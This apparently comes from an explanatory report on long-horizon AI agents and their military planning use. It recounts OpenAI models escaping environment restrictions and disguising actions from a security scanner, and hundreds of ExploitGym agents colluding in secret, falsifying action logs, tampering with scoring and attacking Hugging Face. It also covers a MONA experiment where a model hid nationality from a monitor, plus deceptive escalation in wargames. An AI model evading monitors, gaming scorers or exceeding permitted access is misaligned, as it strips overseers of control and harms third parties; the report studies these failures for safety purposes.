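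Hägele and colleagues caution that their tasks had clear right answers, so the models had not learned to pursue the wrong thing. Where developers reward the wrong thing in training, the researchers expect consistent errors to outweigh inconsistent ones as models improve. Their results are good evidence about how the models of 2025 made mistakes on well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence about agents that have learned to get a high score by any available means.

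### Oversight over thousands of steps

Even accidents become harder to prevent as tasks get longer. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful act at each step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one harmful act is about 0.1%. Over 10,000 steps, it is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

A person who spent ten seconds checking each step of a 10,000-step run would need almost 28 hours. An automatic monitor that stopped 90% of harmful acts would reduce the risk of harm per run from about 10% to about 1%. But if it also flagged one harmless step in a thousand, it would raise ten false alarms per run, or more than a hundred for every real one, and the people reviewing them would soon stop looking closely.

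Little research has addressed this problem. Of the 1,419 papers on long tasks that Chen and colleagues first collected, only ten were mainly about why long runs break down, how reliable they are or how to oversee them. A second search, aimed mostly at this gap, added 128 papers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes two cases of unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not caught. Both involved an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

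In the first case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used for its expenditure horizon. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which told participants to submit results publicly. Restrictions on its environment were supposed to prevent this, but after about an hour it found a way around them and published its result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

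In the second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was doing until the scanner no longer recognised it. The model stated that it was getting around the scanner, both to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable on its own, even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A monitor that judges one step at a time, like the one in the illustration, could miss such a sequence.

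OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, because it had found that models forget them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until a user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

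OpenAI gives no success rates for the monitor, and nobody outside the company has checked the account. The first case is still informative because the model had no distant goal of its own. It was only trying to complete a task with contradictory instructions, and its persistence was enough to turn a forgotten or overruled instruction into a security breach.

OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards with the redeployed model since restoring access several weeks earlier. The week before that statement, agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests had been involved in a much larger failure.

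### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve data as proof. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

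Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
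|---|---|
| 8 | One agent starts the main message board; more than 50 others join within hours |
| 9–10 | Agents form large joint projects to deceive the program that scores them |
| 11 | Hundreds of agents turn to attacking Hugging Face and gain access to its servers |
| 12 | Activity drops as many agents' runs end |
| 13 | The last significant attack takes place |

Most of these agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began looking for a way to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents had a cheat for every task within four hours. However, they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they spent the following days trying to fake or alter that record or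 interfere with the scoring. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

The assumption was wrong. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the original cheat would have worked. Hundreds of agents pursued an elaborate solution to a problem that did not exist, and some crashed or ruined their own runs along the way.

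The agents organised themselves well enough to do things that METR thinks no single agent of similar ability could have done. The agent that started the board passed its research on to a later one, which became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents developed conventions for claiming tasks and vetoing one another's actions. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. The projects could therefore continue after an individual agent's run ended.

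The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the attack to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

This incident is strong evidence for one part of the instrumental-goals argument. Agents trying only to pass a test sought more access, hid their actions and interfered with people's means of checking them, because these seemed useful for passing. It is not evidence that the agents had long-term ambitions. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". A reader replied with the simpler interpretation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. The two views are compatible, because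 a system that tries this hard is dangerous whatever its final goals are.

The incident also bears on the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, because it shows that a safety-relevant test can itself be dangerous. The agents attacked a real company during one. The test was still informative, since the agents took little trouble to hide their reasoning and their motives could be reconstructed. A more capable group might not leave such a record. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it.

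METR's findings have limits. Its staff had to leave much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data, and staff could not question the main model involved. OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions in advance. Those questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says this did not affect anything important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

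### Rewarding steps without waiting for the outcome

If agents learn to cheat because training rewards the final score, developers could change what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a method for doing this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to do something now that makes cheating possible later. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step, as if the discount factor were 0. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action leads to. In the database migration, an agent would get a high rating for starting to write to both databases, because an engineer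 can see why that will help. The agent would get no credit for a strange step that happened to produce a good result.

The team tested MONA in three settings where cheating takes more than one step. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got one reward if the tests were correct and another if the code passed. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for correctness, but the code then earns 1 point on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the first reward, which is 1 in both cases, so the model has no reason to make the tests easy. In the experiment, the model with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests. It earned more reward than the MONA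 model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

The second setting was a simulated loan office. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers designed the task so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it described the same figures in a suspicious tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

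The monitor may have had little to do with this behavior, even though the model appears to be learning to evade it. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third setting was a simple grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera can score twice. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's ratings less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer training horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

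MONA stops working if the ratings depend on results. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried rating each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model used it to make the right decision. The model went back to hiding the nationality in its summaries. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just returns the answers its tests expect, so developers have to make the steps small enough to judge. An agent may also learn to make bad steps look good to the overseer, or it may have picked up unwanted goals from another part of its training.

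MONA's main drawback is reduced ability. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer could not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. OpenAI Five played better when its training took more distant consequences into account, and MONA removes that source of skill.

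For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could manage by watching for cheating and correcting it. In July 2026, the agents at OpenAI cheated for days before anyone stopped them, which weakens that advice. But it's unclear how well MONA would work for such agents. The language-model experiments with MONA had only two steps, and an overseer who rates each of 10,000 steps in advance has as much work as one who checks them afterwards. A developer could leave most of the rating to another AI model, but would then have to trust that model's judgement about which steps are safe.

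## What longer planning would mean for military use

Armed forces plan on very different timescales, and an AI system that plans well on one may do badly on another. Controlling a vehicle or a single engagement takes seconds to minutes, so the system has to react quickly and look only a short way ahead. A trained policy may be enough for this. The closest evidence comes from game-playing agents such as AlphaStar, which acted without search after enormous amounts of practice. Simulators can supply similar practice for flying or intercepting missiles, but the attacks on KataGo show that a well-practised system can still have weaknesses that an opponent can find.

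Operational planning covers days to months. Planners decide which forces go where, in what order, and how fuel, ammunition and spare parts reach them. Many of these steps depend on each other. For example, aircraft can't operate from a new base until its fuel has arrived. Formal planning tests include delivery tasks that are a simple version of this problem. The best language models can solve many of them, but nobody in those tests hides information or tries to stop the deliveries. Simulated businesses are closer to real conditions, and agents running them often failed to act on their own notes.

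In a crisis between states, a government may make only a few strategic choices. Some can't be undone, and their effects depend on what a rival believes and does next. The evidence from AI systems is weakest here because nobody has an accurate simulator of such a crisis, and there have been too few real crises to learn from. Even Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, did not plan its messages beyond the current turn.

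### Generating and comparing courses of action

Planning software for the operational level produces *courses of action*, which are proposed sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent. The software starts from the goal, the available forces and data about them, such as range and fuel use. It generates many combinations of routes, timings and supporting units, and discards any that break a fixed rule, such as a flight beyond an aircraft's range. It then simulates the rest and ranks the results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official US Air Force article by Henley, quotes Colonel John Ohlund's example of a bomber that could approach from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling or reconnaissance.

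Suppose an island base needs supplies within ten days. One ship could bring 600 tonnes and has an 80% chance of arriving in time. Alternatively, 40 flights could bring 15 tonnes each, and each flight has a 70% chance of getting through.

| | One ship | 40 flights that fail independently | 40 flights that all fail in the same storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of delivering at least 300 tonnes | 80% | 99.8% | 70% |
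| Chance of delivering at least 500 tonnes | 80% | 2% | 70% |

If the flights fail independently, they are a better choice than the ship for a base that needs 300 tonnes but a terrible one for a base that needs 500, so somebody has to decide how many tonnes are enough before the software can rank the plans. If the only danger is a storm that would ground every flight, the ship is better in both cases. Running the simulation more times would not show which assumption about the flights is correct.

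### The US Air Force's experiments

In September 2025, the US Air Force compared AI tools with military staff in Las Vegas, in the third of a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six companies and one Air Force team tested their tools alongside staff from the US, Canada and the UK. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

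Henley reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. Ohlund, who directs the programme, also said the tools were up to 90% faster. If that means 90% less time, the tools would have needed almost two minutes, so the official figures don't quite agree.

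The comparison favoured the tools in several ways. It compared the best tool with people in general, and neither article gives the other tools' validity rates or the number of plans scored. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and had given them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff also had to work with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. For the best tool, the company's own developers had reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written briefing into a form the software could use, and the one-minute figure presumably leaves out the time this took.

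The people and the tools worked from the same briefing of about 20 pages. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools used all of it. This is an advantage in staff work, where a plan can fail because somebody overlooked a missile's range.

The experiment is good evidence that software can quickly produce valid short plans from a well-prepared briefing, but weak evidence about planning campaigns that last for months. The scores were for the proposed plans, not for the results of carrying them out. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's planning framework. If each step had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 13 would be right only 67% of the time. Ohlund said none of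 the companies' six tools was ready for operational use.

The previous experiment, DASH 2, had the narrower task of matching weapons to targets. An Air Force general told reporters that AI tools generated ten plans in roughly eight seconds, compared with three plans in about 16 minutes for human staff, though not all of the AI plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the tools' accuracy as on par with people's. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, although according to the article a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The tools were faster than people in both experiments, but whether their output was also better depended on the task and the tool.

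### Thunderforge

Some companies promise planning over much longer periods. Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the US military, is working on Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's blog, Tadross and Jonker (2026) claim that US operational plans take two years to write and are often out of date by the time they are printed. They say Thunderforge will let planners explore many versions of a plan. Agents "will be designed" to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test the plan's assumptions, and they say the plan will then adapt as the battlefield changes.

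These are a vendor's claims, and they mostly describe intended features, not results. A physics-based simulation can calculate how far an aircraft will get on a full tank, but not how an opposing commander will respond. If the simulation assumes the wrong response, the same error will affect thousands of runs.

Tadross and Jonker compare the advantage of such a system to that of a chess player who makes three moves for every one the opponent makes. The comparison treats producing a plan as if it were making a move. Faster planning also helps only if the system can tell good plans from bad ones. AlphaZero, for example, beat Stockfish despite examining far fewer positions per second.

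### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied strategic choices mostly by putting language models in charge of fictional countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that used models now several generations old. Eight copies of one model each led a country for 14 simulated days. Every day they could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences.

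The researchers scored each action by severity, with −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for nuclear use. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. None of the five models' scores fell by a statistically significant amount in any of the three scenarios.

In the scenario without an initial conflict, nuclear use made up only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, but the eight countries took so many actions that this came to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and acknowledge that they did not test enough without conflicting goals.

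*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in longer confrontations between two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios had a deadline.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. The wins in the table exclude games that a model played against itself.

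| Model | Share of its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with one. A safety test without time pressure could therefore have missed this behaviour. Payne notes that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so its effect can't be fully separated from the scenario's other details.

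All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that adds random accidents changed it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the final turn, which looks like a long deception. Payne writes that the model "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether this was intentional. On the last turn, its public signal matched the action it chose. A model could have played the same way without planning ahead, by reacting to the approaching deadline. Written reasoning from the early turns that included a plan to hold back and strike later would be stronger evidence of long-term planning.

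### Model tendencies and game rules

League and Dawson, writing in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, describe a wargame about a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in which AI players mostly avoided escalation. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The second version gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on Red's terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

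League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Suppose they ran each one three times. If such games led to nuclear use 95% of the time, three runs in a row without nuclear use would happen about once in 8,000 tries, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference from Payne's results. But the designs differ in more than one way. League and Dawson's players had no assigned goals in the first two versions and could describe any move they liked, while Payne's models chose from a list. League and Dawson say they don't know which change mattered.

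Some of the reasoning in Payne's games supports the idea that instructions matter. Claude justified a threat of strategic nuclear attack by citing its role as the aggressor and the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have been role-play. But models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic attack within 16 turns. This difference could partly be luck, since each pairing played only one game.

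Neither study can separate a model's tendencies from the effects of the rules, because neither varied them independently. A better experiment would run several models with and without an assigned objective, and with listed and free-form moves, many times in each combination. If every model escalated only when it had an objective, the rules would be the main cause. Escalation by just one model, in every version, would suggest that the model's own tendencies were responsible. An instruction to win might also make some models much more aggressive than others, in which case both the model and the rules would matter.

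*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) keeps the history of a crisis the same up to the tenth round and changes only the language of the prompt. However, a nuclear launch in this game guarantees victory without retaliation, which makes it very unlike a real crisis. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, and the researchers got all nine to take part by presenting it as a move in an academic game. A model's choices in a wargame may therefore differ from the advice it would give an official who asked a direct question.

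Analysts also disagree about what games between AI players can show. Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that these games can help researchers understand language models but reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that human players hold grudges, forget things and care about survival in ways that a model doesn't reproduce. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems may soon make such decisions together, so the models are worth studying too. That is a good reason to study them as advisers, but Rivera and Payne gave the models full control, so their results don't show how often a person would have rejected the model's choice.

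### More options and less time

The best-supported benefit of AI planning is giving staff more options sooner. Henley reports that an Air Force lieutenant in the Las Vegas experiment called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. Software could also revise a plan quickly when a port closes or a unit arrives late.

Staff could also test their assumptions against an opponent that is always available. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which people from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI, with a model of Russia's priorities and limits on escalation. It concludes that AI can keep up effective opposition and put pressure on human decision-makers. Planners who rehearsed many times against such an opponent might find weaknesses they had missed, but they might also learn strategies that work only against the model of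 Russia.

Whether faster planning leaves people more time to think depends on what the other side does. Suppose a commander has an hour to respond to an attack and the staff need 19 minutes to prepare options, which leaves 41 minutes to consider them. A tool that prepares the options in one minute leaves 59. But if the opponent has similar tools and the commander must now respond within ten minutes, only nine are left. Both sides could therefore have less time to think after buying software meant to give them more.

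Shorter decision times are especially dangerous with nuclear weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that escalation could come from automated systems reacting to each other while people act on incomplete information, even if no AI system starts a conflict on its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that time pressure might lead governments to delegate launch decisions. Several countries have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but the Soviet "dead hand" system was an earlier step towards automated launch, and states losing ground might find such a system attractive.

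People may also be unable to check what the software produces. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. Another program could screen the solutions first, as a validator checks a PDDL plan, but it could not account for facts missing from its data.

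Human reviewers may trust a recommendation too readily because it comes from a machine (automation bias), or notice mainly the parts that agree with what they already believe (confirmation bias). *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists both among the human limits that affect how people use AI systems, though Rautenbach notes that decision-support tools could in theory reduce the biases that cloud human judgement. Scale AI's proposal would rely heavily on human reviewers. Under it, commanders would stop examining every piece of data ("in the loop") and instead set the aims and supervise the software ("on the loop").

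Adversaries could exploit a planner that behaves predictably. An opponent with a copy of a military planning model, or a closely related commercial model, could practise against it, as the programs that beat KataGo did. League and Dawson note that every copy of a model has the same biases, so consulting more copies would not remove the weakness. A planner that relies on an opponent's past behaviour is also vulnerable when that behaviour changes. In Payne's games, Gemini twice predicted restraint from GPT-5.2 because of its past behaviour, just before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply.

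These risks depend on the model and the job, so they can't be judged in general. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that nobody can determine which military uses, if any, a model is suitable for without a rigorous understanding of its biases and failures. In *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues review 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and call for more research on safety and on explaining what the models do. They believe that language models are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning. The wargames described here only weakly support that belief, because a model that wins under invented rules may still give bad advice in a real crisis.

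### US policy on human judgement

The main US policy on human judgement over force is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation.

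The directive covers weapon systems, so software that only proposes a supply route or a list of targets generally falls outside it, even though the proposals may determine what people later attack. If the software passed its choices directly to a weapon that could act on them, the combined system could fall under the directive. Ohlund said that the DASH tools still let people make the final decisions, but that statement describes how the tools are meant to work and sets no standard for how closely people must examine a plan.

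Lawmakers have paid more attention to nuclear launch. According to Stanford HAI, a bipartisan bill in 2023 proposed to block federal money for AI that launches nuclear weapons or selects their targets without meaningful human control. Such a rule would keep a person in charge of the launch but still allow software to prepare the options, predict the enemy's response to each and recommend an option minutes before the decision.
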